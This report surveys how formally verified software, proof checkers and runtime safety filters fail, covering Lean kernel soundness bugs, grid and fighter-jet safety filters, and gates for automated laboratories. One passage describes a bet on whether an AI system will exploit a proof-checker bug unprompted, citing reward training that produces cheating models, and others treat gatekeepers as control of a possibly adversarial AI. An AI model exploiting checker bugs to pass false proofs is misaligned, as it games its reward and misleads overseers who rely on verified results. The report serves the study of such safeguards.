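None of this exposed a memory error in lean-zip's own code. The buffer overflow was in the runtime, the software that runs Lean programs, and it affected every version of Lean up to then. Claude also found a way to crash the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, a part the agents had proved nothing about. A tiny file can be labeled as holding an enormous amount of data, and lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory without checking.

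The theorem that decompression undoes compression applies only to files that lean-zip has compressed, but an attacker can send any bytes, so the theorem can't be the main reason for the good result. Claude, still unaware of the proofs, credited Lean's type system, the rules a program must satisfy before Lean will compile it. These rules exclude many memory errors whether or not anyone proves a theorem about compression.

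For comparison, Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes an AI agent that tested the ordinary zlib in July. The agent dismissed a crash that real programs would almost never cause, then found several problems that were more serious. The two tests used different models and different rules for what counted, so the comparison only suggests that the verified version is safer.

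### False proofs that a checker accepted

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof and detected no gaps in it, because the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the core that checks proofs.

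Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False". Anything follows from a contradiction, so a bug like this can affect every theorem. According to Lean's release notes for 28 July 2026, the bug also got past comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report, according to a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

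The usual safeguard is a second checker written by other people. But as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out, the disproof had also passed Nanoda, an independent checker. Nanoda had a different bug from the one in Lean's kernel, and Kumar's proof could exploit both. Two checkers are still safer than one, but someone who can search both for bugs may be able to get an invalid proof past both.

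Lean's release notes for 22 July credit Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with finding an earlier kernel bug. It added little danger because exploiting it required running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and such code could already get bad proofs accepted in simpler ways. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct. That flaw was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text.

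When a tool hands proof steps to an automatic solver, its proofs also depend on the solver being correct. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes an error in one such solver that could invalidate proofs about zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it.

People found most of the Lean bugs by deliberately looking for them. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a bet, for money, between two people on whether an AI system will exploit such a bug without being asked. The person betting that this will happen argues that AI companies have strong reasons to train models on proofs, and that training for a reward regularly produces models that cheat. OpenAI has reported several soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and the same person says it is unclear whether OpenAI was looking for all of them.

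### Where the failures lay

The table sorts the failures from the three bug hunts. For CompCert, it includes only mistranslations and the two errors in the processor description, because Yang and colleagues don't say where the compiler's few crashes came from.

| Where the failure lay | CompCert | IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | lean-zip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Model of the environment | 2 | 0 | 0 |
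| Unverified neighbouring code | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Checker and its tools | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Runtime | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hardware | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Neighbouring code accounts for 18 of the 26 failures, though the boundaries between the categories are not sharp. For instance, Chapar's problem with lost messages could also count as a wrong model of the network.

The count of specification errors is probably too low. Attackers and fuzzers notice crashes and wrong results, but a program that correctly follows a faulty specification may look fine. The CLEVER audit examined specifications directly and found half of them faulty. Experienced developers make such mistakes too. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon's cloud business.

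The hardware row is empty because nobody looked. Heiser warns that if a processor has a bug, or someone makes it misbehave, "all bets are off". Such attacks may also matter for AI. In October 2026, Lyngaas reported that tampering with the hardware that runs major AI models can make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers (*AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). A proof about the software would normally assume that this can't happen.

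### How much does the pattern prove?

Part of the pattern is true by definition, so no test could contradict it. If the checker is sound and every assumption is true, the theorem is true, so any violation must come from the trusted base. Tests can measure how often the assumptions fail and how much harm results.

The false Collatz disproof is the most worrying result by this measure, because the kernel is the part of the trusted base that experts have examined most closely, and confidence in AI-written proofs depends on it. However, none of these accounts describes a working program that did harm because a checker had accepted a false proof about it. The known bugs were also fixed quickly. A kernel bug needs fixing only once, and people can then recheck all their old proofs, while a wrong specification has to be found and corrected separately for each program.

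HACMS is the best evidence that a system can be stronger than its unverified parts. The Red Team controlled all of the Linux partition and still could not affect the flight, because seL4's proof does not depend on the programs inside a partition behaving well. Verdi's proof did depend on its shim layer, so a mistake there was enough to crash the server. A designer can therefore leave a lot of software unverified, provided that the theorem holds whatever that software does. A gatekeeper needs such a theorem, because it has to keep its guarantee even if the AI system behind it behaves as badly as possible.

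This evidence comes from a small and unusual sample. People verify software that is small, important and easy to specify, and experts usually do the work. Testers choose the systems that interest them. The main account of HACMS comes from people who worked on it or at DARPA. Failed attacks often go unpublished, which would make verified systems look weaker than they are. Successful attacks by spies and criminals often go unpublished too, which would make the systems look stronger, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

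The sample also contains no models of the physical world. Only two of the 26 failures were in the model of the environment, and both involved a processor, whose model can be checked against a written manual. Roads and power grids have no complete manual, so models of them are likely to fail more often.

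## Can power grids, vehicles and aircraft be controlled with guarantees?

Engineers can prove that a controller keeps a power grid or an aircraft within set limits, provided the machine behaves as their mathematical model describes. Most recent proofs concern simulated systems. One safety filter of this kind has flown on a modified F-16 fighter, and an older system that works on a similar principle has saved pilots from fatal crashes since 2014. The model is the weak point because it can misdescribe the machine's motion or the disturbances acting on it without anyone noticing.

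### An untrusted controller with a backup

The usual design pairs an unverified, high-performance controller with a simple backup that engineers have verified. In the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001, the high-performance controller proposes each command, and a monitor checks whether the machine is close to the edge of its safe range. If it is, the backup takes over. Engineers call this runtime assurance. They have since used it in flight control and spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for critical engineering. A gatekeeper that supervises a running machine works in the same way.

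*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the learned controller may act only while the conditions its safety argument depends on hold. The backup should also work differently from the main controller because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes, two copies of the same software can fail together.

### A monitor for grid frequency

The alternating current in a power grid has a frequency of 50 or 60 hertz. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. According to *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026), deviations of more than 0.5 hertz can make protective equipment disconnect parts of the grid and, in severe cases, cause a blackout.

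Let x be the deviation in hertz. A very simple world model gives the deviation one step later, x′, as:

*x′ = 0.9x + u + w*

Left alone, the grid corrects a tenth of the deviation x at each step. The AI's command is u, and w is a disturbance, such as a factory switching on. The model assumes that w always stays between −0.05 and 0.05, and the specification requires x to stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

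The monitor accepts a command only if 0.9x + u lies between −0.45 and 0.45. Otherwise it sends the backup command, u = 0.

| Deviation now | AI's proposal | 0.9x + u | Monitor's response | Largest deviation one step later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.06 | Accepts | 0.11 |
| 0.40 | +0.05 | 0.41 | Accepts | 0.46 |
| 0.40 | +0.20 | 0.56 | Rejects and sends 0 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | +0.01 | 0.46 | Rejects and sends 0 | 0.50 |

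To prove this, suppose the deviation x is at most 0.5 in either direction. The backup then passes the check, because 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so 0.9x + u is at most 0.45 in size whichever command goes through. The disturbance adds at most 0.05, so the next deviation is also at most 0.5. The same argument applies at every later step, even if the AI is trying to cause a blackout.

### A disturbance the model left out

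Suppose a large data centre suddenly disconnects and w reaches 0.08. If the deviation is already 0.5, the backup brings it to 0.45 and the disturbance pushes it to 0.53, outside the safe range. The proof is still valid because it covered only disturbances up to 0.05, but that limit in the world model was too low.

At a deviation of 0.53, the backup's action of doing nothing gives 0.477, which also fails the monitor's check. If the disturbance stayed at 0.08 and the backup kept doing nothing, the deviation would gradually rise towards 0.8.

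Reliability organisations have begun to report unexpected drops in demand from large users, with swings in frequency and voltage, according to *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?* (2026), a study of grids that host AI data centres.

Restoring the guarantee would require a stronger backup as well as a corrected number in the model. To allow for disturbances of 0.08, the monitor would have to limit 0.9x + u to 0.42, but at a deviation of 0.5 the current backup gives 0.45. The grid's operator might have to buy new equipment, such as a battery that always pushes against the deviation with u = −0.1x. That would bring 0.5 down to 0.40, which is within the new limit.

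Operators can detect the mistake before it does harm. After each step, if they know x, u and x′, they can calculate the disturbance w by subtraction. A disturbance of 0.08 is harmless when the grid is near its normal frequency, but it contradicts the model. The monitor that Ammann proposes would continuously compare w with the model.

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

In the grid example, the size of the deviation is a barrier certificate. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, describe a barrier certificate as a function that separates a system's starting states from its unsafe ones. In its simplest form, it gives each state a number that meets three conditions:

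- Every permitted starting state has a number at or below some chosen level.
- Every unsafe state has a number above that level.
- No step that the model allows can take the system from at or below the level to above it.

The level in the grid example is 0.5. With such a function, nobody needs to check the system's possible paths one by one, because none of them can cross the level.

A Lyapunov function must keep decreasing until the system settles. With no disturbance and no commands, the size of the grid's deviation is also a Lyapunov function, since it shrinks by a tenth at each step. In general, though, a stable grid can exceed a frequency limit before it settles, and a barrier certificate proves only that the grid stays within its limits, where it can keep fluctuating forever.

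### Certificates for random events

A strict maximum for a disturbance is often unrealistic. Larger swings in wind or demand may only become less and less likely. A supermartingale certificate allows for this by bounding a probability. It gives each state a number V with these properties:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 on every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the average value of V one step later is no higher than V now.

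The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V at the start. For example, if V starts at 0.001 in each of a million runs, and each run stops if it becomes unsafe, the expected total of V over all the runs never exceeds 1,000. Each unsafe run contributes at least 1 to that total and no run contributes less than 0, so on average at most 1,000 runs can become unsafe.

Suppose an island power station checks its fuel once a week. The stock rises by one unit with probability 2/3 and falls by one unit with probability 1/3, and the unsafe state is an empty tank. With s units in stock, V = 1/2ˢ is a certificate. It equals 1 when the tank is empty. Each week it halves with probability 2/3 and doubles with probability 1/3, and since 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1, it does not change on average. A station that starts with ten units therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever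 running out.

This calculation assumed a tank that never fills up. If the tank holds only 20 units, the stock cannot rise when the tank is full. V then rises slightly on average, so the third condition fails. Given enough time, the station is certain to run out. One can still bound the chance of running out within a fixed period by adding the largest average weekly rise in V for each week. Over ten years, that chance is at most about 0.11 percent.

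ARIA funds a theory project at the University of Birmingham, led by Mirco Giacobbe, to extend supermartingale certificates to temporal logic. Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements about what happens over time, such as "after every fault, the power eventually returns".

### Finding a certificate for a large system

Giacobbe also worked on an early method for finding certificates automatically, described in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020). The method trained a neural network to behave like a Lyapunov function on a set of sample states. A solver then tried to prove that the network met the Lyapunov conditions everywhere in a region. If it found a state where they failed, it added that state to the samples and training resumed.

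The main difficulty is the number of variables. A checker that tries ten values of each variable needs 100 samples for two variables and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. Alavi and colleagues avoid this by considering only monotone systems, in which raising any variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. In their model of motorway traffic, for example, more cars on one stretch never lead to fewer cars elsewhere a moment later. If the danger is too many cars, the worst case in any range of traffic levels is the one with the most cars on every stretch, so a checker needs to test only that case.

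Alavi and colleagues certified a simulated motorway with 1,000 variables in about nine minutes. The certificate shows that if traffic density starts at 5 or less on every stretch, it never exceeds 40 anywhere. They also certified a network of 13,659 oscillators in about 13 minutes, using 13,666 queries to a simulator. On both problems, one rival method did not finish within 12 hours and another ran out of memory.

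The oscillator network uses the layout of a power-grid test case, but its nodes are simple oscillators, not detailed generators. The guarantee also depends on the system being monotone, which the method assumes without checking. Alavi and colleagues point out that a non-monotone system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their largest results are for systems that are already monotone.

Another way to handle a large system is to certify its parts separately. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, each part has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. For the toy grid, suppose local demand contributes at most 0.02 to the disturbance and a neighbouring region is guaranteed to contribute at most 0.03. The total is then within the 0.05 that the local proof assumes, so the proof holds. The neighbour's guarantee may in turn depend on the local grid without making the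 argument circular, because each region's behaviour at one step depends only on the other's behaviour at the previous step.

*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) works out the algebra for combining such certificates, including a version of Lyapunov functions for systems with inputs. The paper leaves software that uses the algebra to check actual systems for later work. ARIA funded the research.

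### How much of a power grid can anyone certify?

Albustami and colleagues tested a safety filter on detailed simulations of two standard test grids, one with four generators and one with ten. The filter sits between the existing controllers and the generators. Every 20 milliseconds, it searches for the command closest to the controllers' proposal that keeps frequency and voltage within their limits. A separate program calculates a tube that contains every path the grid could take under the permitted disturbances. If the whole tube lies within the limits, the grid is safe for the period the tube covers.

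The certificates cover voltage on the smaller grid and frequency on the larger one, for a 2 percent rise in demand with a forecast error of 1 percent. They apply to periods of 1.5 and 2.5 seconds. On the larger grid, frequency stayed at least 0.4 Hz inside the limit, and the calculation took about eight minutes.

The filter had no such guarantee in harsher tests:

| Test | Without the filter | With the filter |
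|---|---|---|
| Smaller grid loses a generator | Frequency leaves the safe range | It still leaves the range, by slightly less |
| Larger grid loses a generator | Frequency stays in range | The filter has nothing to do |
| Demand on the larger grid rises 15% | Voltage leaves the safe range | The worst violation is about 5.6 times smaller |
| Demand on the larger grid rises 20% | The simulated grid collapses after 2.6 seconds | The grid survives, but voltage leaves the range |

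In the failed cases, the generators' controls were too weak to keep the grid within its limits, so no permitted command was safe and the filter chose the least bad one. Preventing a collapse is useful, but it isn't what the theorem guarantees.

Choosing which disturbances to permit was also difficult. Albustami and colleagues first limited how sharply demand could change, but the limits still allowed it to change by about 4,000 times its normal size within 1.5 seconds, which no grid could withstand. They then allowed only small errors around a forecast, which made a proof possible. However, a data centre that disconnects without warning could easily cause a forecast error of more than 1 percent.

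The method doesn't yet scale to large networks. On a 140-node grid, the preparatory calculations did not finish in a practical time. The filter was also sometimes too slow. In the hardest test, it had 20 milliseconds available and took 15 on average but 87 at worst.

### A neural network for wind turbines

When demand jumps, a wind turbine can support the grid for a few seconds by drawing energy from its spinning rotor. Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to set how much energy to draw (*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*). They calculated near-optimal responses to many known disturbances, then trained the network to copy those responses without being given the disturbance. A constraint during training forced the network to have a Lyapunov function. A simpler linear controller could not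 copy the responses across disturbances of different sizes.

The test of the network used a detailed simulation of a small 60 Hz grid with two diesel generators and three wind turbines. After a sudden power imbalance of 0.75 megawatts, the frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the network and to about 59.5 Hz with it. The safe limit was 59.5 Hz.

The paper proves only that a simplified model with four variables is stable, meaning that it settles down after a disturbance, although the title refers to guaranteed performance. It does not prove that the frequency stays above 59.5 Hz, and in some runs of the simplified model the frequency dipped slightly below that limit. Kamal and colleagues reply that such short dips rarely trigger protective equipment and that operators could set a more cautious limit. The stability proof also leaves out a rule, included in the detailed simulation, that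 ignores very small commands from the network.

Grid operators are unlikely to rely on this kind of evidence soon. They have a duty to keep the power on, so they judge new equipment by its worst case. According to *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025), operators in the United States, Britain and Australia are considering safety filters to connect more renewable generators. Nobody yet knows how much the filters would interfere with services the generators are supposed to provide, such as frequency support.

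### Aircraft that avoid collisions

Aviation provided some of the first well-known proofs about neural networks. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in 2018 as the successor to the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry. The version for drones, ACAS Xu, relies on very large tables of advice, which researchers compressed into 45 small neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved several properties of these networks, for example that a network advises a sharp right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. They also found that one network violated another property.

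Each network had only 300 hidden neurons, and the theorems covered only the advice the networks gave. Whether two aircraft avoid colliding also depends on how they move and whether they follow the advice, so a full safety proof needs a model of flight as well.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is the clearest example of runtime assurance in routine use. It compares a fighter's path with the terrain below and, if it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The untrusted controller is the pilot, who may have passed out from high g-forces. Air Combat Command requires the system to act only when the aircraft would otherwise crash, because taking control too often would also be dangerous.

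Between 1992 and 2004, American F-16s flew into the ground 34 times and 24 people died, according to DefenceTalk. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that such crashes account for three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that a system that automatically pulls the aircraft up could prevent 98 percent of these crashes. Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, credits it in *Auto GCAS* with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Despite the company's involvement, these rescues are persuasive evidence for the system's architecture. They are not evidence for the value of a proof, because these accounts credit engineering and flight tests and do not mention a theorem.

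### A safety filter on a fighter jet

In September 2024, a filter backed by a mathematical proof flew on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 the US Air Force modified for experiments. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) say they believe this was the first flight of a barrier-based controller on a full-size aeroplane. Singletary runs a company that develops such filters.

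The backup is a level 180-degree turn. At every moment, the filter simulates what would happen if the turn began immediately. If the aircraft would stay within its limits, the current state counts as safe. The filter does not switch abruptly to the backup. It blends the two commands:

*command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command*

When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. λ rises to 1 as the aircraft reaches the edge of the safe region.

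The team ran 14 tests over five flights, during which the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the filter kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed against both limits. In a ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly turned towards a forbidden area and dived towards the altitude floor, but the jet never crossed either boundary.

The jet did exceed its g-force limits by fractions of a g. In one test, those limits were 0.2 g and 4 g. In the model, the actual g-force moves steadily towards the commanded value and never passes it, so keeping the command within the limits keeps the actual force within them too. In reality, the jet's controls respond in a more complicated way, and the force overshot. As with the disturbance of 0.08 in the toy grid, the error was in the model rather than the reasoning.

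The model also left out much else, including wind, but the altitude limits held, probably because the filter intervened well before the jet reached the floor, which left room for errors in the model. The g-force limit had no such margin, so Singletary and colleagues propose adding a margin or using a more detailed model of the controls.

These tests also had a human at the controls, although AI can fly the VISTA. In an earlier simulation, described in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network flew a detailed model of the VISTA towards another aircraft, and a filter steered it clear. Replacing the human with a neural network should not affect a proof that allows for any command. But the network may push against the limits far more often than a person would, and so be more likely to reach conditions where the model of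 the aircraft is wrong. According to *GURU*, the engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE are also still developing their joint standard for learned components in aircraft.

### Cars and drones

Singletary and colleagues had earlier tested the same kind of filter outdoors on small drones. It stopped a drone flying at more than 100 km/h before it crossed a virtual wall. Like the VISTA tests, this relied on accurate position measurements. The HACMS vehicle tests had examined the security of onboard software, which is a separate problem from whether the model of motion is right.

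Bad measurements weaken a guarantee even when the model is perfect. If the toy grid's meter can be wrong by 0.02, the monitor may accept a command that makes 0.9x + u as high as 0.468, and the next deviation could reach 0.518. Engineers can allow for a small error like this by tightening the limit. But a car's camera may miss a pedestrian completely, and a small margin can't make up for that. For this reason, *Synergistic Simplex* applies runtime assurance to perception, so that learned software and simpler safety software can work together on what the sensors detect.

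The specification for a car can also be too narrow. Most existing filters check for collisions and for leaving the road, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). An electric van could pass these checks and still drive somewhere from which it cannot reach a charger. The framework therefore also checks whether, after a high-level command, the vehicle could still complete its journey, making the required stops, avoiding forbidden areas and staying within its remaining budget.

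### What ARIA's application teams delivered

ARIA's pilot teams were supposed to prepare for tests on real infrastructure, but ARIA cancelled the second phase, which would have paid for those tests. The best-documented pilot is SAILS, HASH's project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team conducted interviews, built mathematical models and a library of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. ARIA says the team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

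This is useful early work on a world model, because the people who run a supply chain know about delays and shortages that aren't written down in any manual. But ARIA reports no certified controller from SAILS and no comparison with how companies plan today. Its programme pages list no results for energy, transport or telecoms.

A supply chain may also need a different kind of system from a power grid. Ammann distinguishes systems that act on their own from planning tools whose recommendations come with a checkable guarantee. A supply chain manager using a planning tool could reject a plan that rests on a bad assumption, but nobody has time to do that when a grid's frequency is falling.

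### Simulation, trials and routine use

| Work | System | Kind of evidence | What the proof covers | Who or what is in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alavi and colleagues | Traffic and oscillator networks | Simulation | Limits on every variable, if the system is monotone | Learned controllers in some cases |
| Albustami and colleagues | Two test grids | Simulation | Voltage or frequency for up to 2.5 seconds after a mild rise in demand | Conventional controllers |
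| Kamal and colleagues | Small diesel and wind grid | Simulation | Stability of a simplified model | Neural network |
| *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing* | Model of the VISTA jet | Simulation | Safe distances in a simpler flight model | Neural network |
| Singletary and colleagues | VISTA jet | Flight trial | Altitude, area and g-force limits in a simplified model | Human pilot |
| Auto GCAS | F-16 and F-35 fighters | Routine use | No proof reported | Human pilot |

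All the learned controllers in the table ran in simulation. The two systems that have flown were supervising people rather than learned controllers, and the one in routine use has no reported proof. Testing a learned controller with a certified filter on a real machine would therefore be more informative than another simulation.

### Why physical tests take so long

Proof checkers and small simulations return results within minutes, but finding out whether the model matches the real machine requires running the machine.

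The VISTA team needed an experimental jet, test pilots and most of two weeks in September to complete 14 tests. Training AI pilots for the same aircraft has taken up to several years, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), though one team flew a new kind of network within six months. According to DefenceTalk, engineers were still testing Auto GCAS more than 25 years after the partnership behind it began.

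Much of the delay comes from preventing accidents during the tests, whereas a software tester can simply restart a program that crashes. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network rejoins a formation under runtime assurance. Every scenario would be simulated first, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over throughout the flight. These precautions take time and money, and they keep the test away from the most dangerous conditions.

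Testing a controller against rare events is even harder, because nobody can produce them on demand. Suppose a grid has 20 large disturbances a year, and its operator wants to be 95 percent confident that a new controller mishandles fewer than one in 1,000. The controller would have to handle about 3,000 disturbances in a row without a failure, which would take about 150 years. A proof could shorten the wait, but only if the operator can measure the disturbances well enough to trust the bounds in the model.

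Those measurements also go out of date. A processor's instruction set stays the same for years, but a grid responds differently as wind and solar farms replace heavy spinning generators. The 0.9 and the 0.05 in the toy model would need regular checking, because a certificate that was sound one year could rest on a false assumption the next.

The backup for a physical system also needs enough physical power to bring the system back to a safe state, which the simulated grids lacked in their hardest tests. A gatekeeper for a computer network can usually block a suspicious message and wait, but a jet can't stop in mid-air, and a grid has to balance supply and demand every second.

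## Can an automated laboratory be given a formal safety guarantee?

No one has yet demonstrated a full safety guarantee for an automated laboratory. Several laboratories check each command against a list of rules before a machine carries it out, and a few researchers have proved narrower properties, for example that a program never mixes liquids from two incompatible groups.

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, turns it into commands for pumps, heaters and robot arms, analyses the measurements and uses the results to choose the next experiment. PNNL (2026), an American government laboratory, reports that preparing an experiment for a laboratory robot can take a scientist and an engineer weeks. Its AI agent now writes the robot's instructions, and automation lets researchers run five to ten times as many experiments as they could by hand. A mistake can also do more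 damage. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command can break equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard.

A laboratory is a more convenient place to try a gatekeeper than a road or a power grid. It is enclosed and full of instruments, and provable-safety researchers can check a model's predictions for many experiments within a day.

### Equipment, reactions and products

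Equipment safety means that robots do not collide, spill things or carry out steps in the wrong order. The rules concern facts that a computer can store as a yes or a no, such as whether a door is open.

Reaction safety means heat and pressure stay within limits and incompatible materials stay apart. A guarantee needs a model of the chemistry, but laboratories exist partly to try reactions nobody has run before.

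Product safety means that whatever leaves the laboratory does no harm. Whether it does harm depends on people and events that the laboratory's instruments cannot measure.

### A rule about a door

Suppose a robot arm works inside a cabinet, and the laboratory has a rule: "Never open the door while the arm is moving." Taken literally, the rule leaves a gap, because the software could open the door first and start the arm afterwards. To make sure that the door is never open while the arm is moving, the gatekeeper needs two checks:

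```
before each command:
    if command is "open door" and arm sensor reads "moving": block
    if command is "start arm" and door sensor reads "open":  block
    otherwise: send the command
```

The proof is short. At the start, the door is closed and the arm is still. Only two commands could lead to an open door and a moving arm, and the gatekeeper blocks each of them exactly when it would do so. The door is therefore never open while the arm is moving, whatever commands the software sends.

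| Door | Arm | Arm sensor | Command | Gatekeeper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Still | Still | Open door | Sends | Safe |
| Closed | Moving | Moving | Open door | Blocks | Safe |
| Open | Still | Still | Start arm | Blocks | Safe |
| Closed | Moving | Still (faulty) | Open door | Sends | The door opens beside a moving arm |

In the last row, the arm sensor had stuck, so the gatekeeper applied its rule correctly to a false reading. The proof assumed that readings match reality and that nobody pulls the door open by hand.

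The gatekeeper can catch some faults of this kind by checking the sensor's reading after each command. If it has just started the arm and the sensor reads "still", something is wrong. But if the sensor fails later, around the time the arm should have finished, the false reading looks normal. A second sensor that works differently would help, unless one fault, such as a loss of power, affects both.

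### Sixteen dangerous changes

The Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, uses a tool called RABIT to check each command in an experiment against a set of rules. The check takes about 0.03 seconds. RABIT stops the experiment if a command breaks a rule, and after a command runs, it compares the devices' reported state with the state it expected. The rules in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) come from three months of recorded commands, the laboratory's scripts and its researchers. Eleven rules should suit most laboratories, such as the rule that an arm may not enter a device whose door is closed, and four are specific to the Hein Lab.

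The researchers first broke every rule on purpose, and RABIT detected each violation. This mainly confirmed that they had programmed the rules correctly. For a harder test, a collaborator played a careless programmer and made 16 potentially dangerous changes to scripts for a test bench with cheap robot arms and mock equipment. RABIT caught eight. An improved version caught 12, including all six that could have broken expensive equipment. Adding a simulator that follows the arm's whole path raised the total to 13. RABIT raised no false alarms, which matters because people start to ignore a tool that often interrupts them. Another laboratory at the university had stopped using its safety sensors because of false alarms and malfunctions.

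The final score is inflated because the researchers had used the same 16 changes to decide what to improve. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating it as the detection rate to expect in practice.

The misses came mostly from an incomplete description of the equipment. RABIT used the size of an empty arm and ignored the extra reach of a glass vial, so the vial hit the platform before the alarm. Two arms from different makers collided because converting between their coordinate systems left an average error of 3 centimetres. The researchers then let only one arm move at a time, or gave each its own space. In other cases, the arm never picked up the vial and the experiment continued without it. The gripper had no sensor, so no rule could have helped. *PREVENT* (2025) adds that the usual sensors on mobile laboratory robots also miss spills and contaminated gloves.

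Someone also has to write the description of the lab's equipment. For the Hein Lab, one researcher spent about three hours entering the details, and finding the mistakes took four more hours. One mistake was a minus sign in place of a plus. RABIT responds to an alarm by stopping the experiment, which can itself be dangerous, because someone could bump into a robot arm that has stopped while holding a volatile substance.

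### Checks on AI-run laboratories

RABIT was built to catch human mistakes, but its checks work the same way if an AI writes the script. Several groups have since placed similar gates between AI models and laboratory machines. The gate in *LabEvolver* (2026) checks that each command is well formed, fits the current stage of the experiment and is physically possible. For example, it stops a robot arm from picking up a pH meter while still holding a test tube. *AEGIS* (2026) adds rules from biology, such as using a fresh pipette tip between a sample and the blank control. Breaking that rule could ruin the result without causing any mechanical problem.

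Most safety rules exist only as sentences in manuals. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate these sentences into conditions that a program can check before each action. They tested the resulting monitors on 100 simulated scenarios, 70 of them unsafe.

| Test | Faults or unsafe scenarios | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RABIT, first version | 16 | 8 | 0 |
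| RABIT, improved and with simulator | The same 16 | 13 | 0 |
| LabGuard, rules translated correctly by people | 70 | 54 | 4 |
| LabGuard, rules translated by the trained model | 70 | 41 | 7 |

Even with correct translations, LabGuard missed 16 unsafe scenarios, some involving reactions that release heat, because its rule language could not express them. Errors in the machine translation caused another 13 misses. As with verified software, turning informal requirements into a precise specification was a weak point. All the tests ran in simulation, without the noisy sensors and badly calibrated arms of a real laboratory.

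A neural network can also detect failures without a list of rules. *LabRobFail* (2026) reports 90.83 percent accuracy at detecting failures that researchers had injected into simulated laboratories, in environments like those the network had trained on. When the network supervised robots during their tasks, their success rate rose by 4 to 16 percentage points. It may detect problems that no rule covers, but about one in eleven of its judgements is wrong, and no proof identifies which ones.

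### Why a temperature limit is not enough

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose a gate that monitors temperature, contact force and the arm's distance from glassware. It divides each safety margin by a fixed scale, so that degrees, newtons and centimetres become comparable, and acts on the smallest:

*margin = the smallest of (T_max − T)/s_T, (F_max − F)/s_F and (d − d_min)/s_d*

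If this number falls below a threshold, or a reading is out of date, the gate blocks further commands and starts a safe shutdown. It keeps monitoring during the long waits while a reaction runs. But a comfortable margin now does not guarantee that the temperature will still be safe in ten minutes.

Suppose a mixture must stay below 80 degrees in a 20-degree room. The reaction's heat output doubles with every 10-degree rise, while cooling grows only in proportion to the difference between the mixture's temperature and the room's.

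| Temperature | Warming from the reaction (degrees per minute) | Cooling (degrees per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 3 |
| 60 | 4 | 4 |
| 70 | 8 | 5 |
| 80 | 16 | 6 |

Below 60 degrees, the mixture cools until it settles, but above 60 it keeps getting hotter even with the heater off. A gate that waits until 80 therefore acts too late, and the limit has to be set just under 60. If the reaction releases 50% more heat than the chemist believed, warming and cooling balance at 50 degrees instead, and a gate set just under 60 is also too late. A barrier certificate could prove that the mixture never reaches 80, but only if the heat figures are right, and nobody has measured them for a new reaction.

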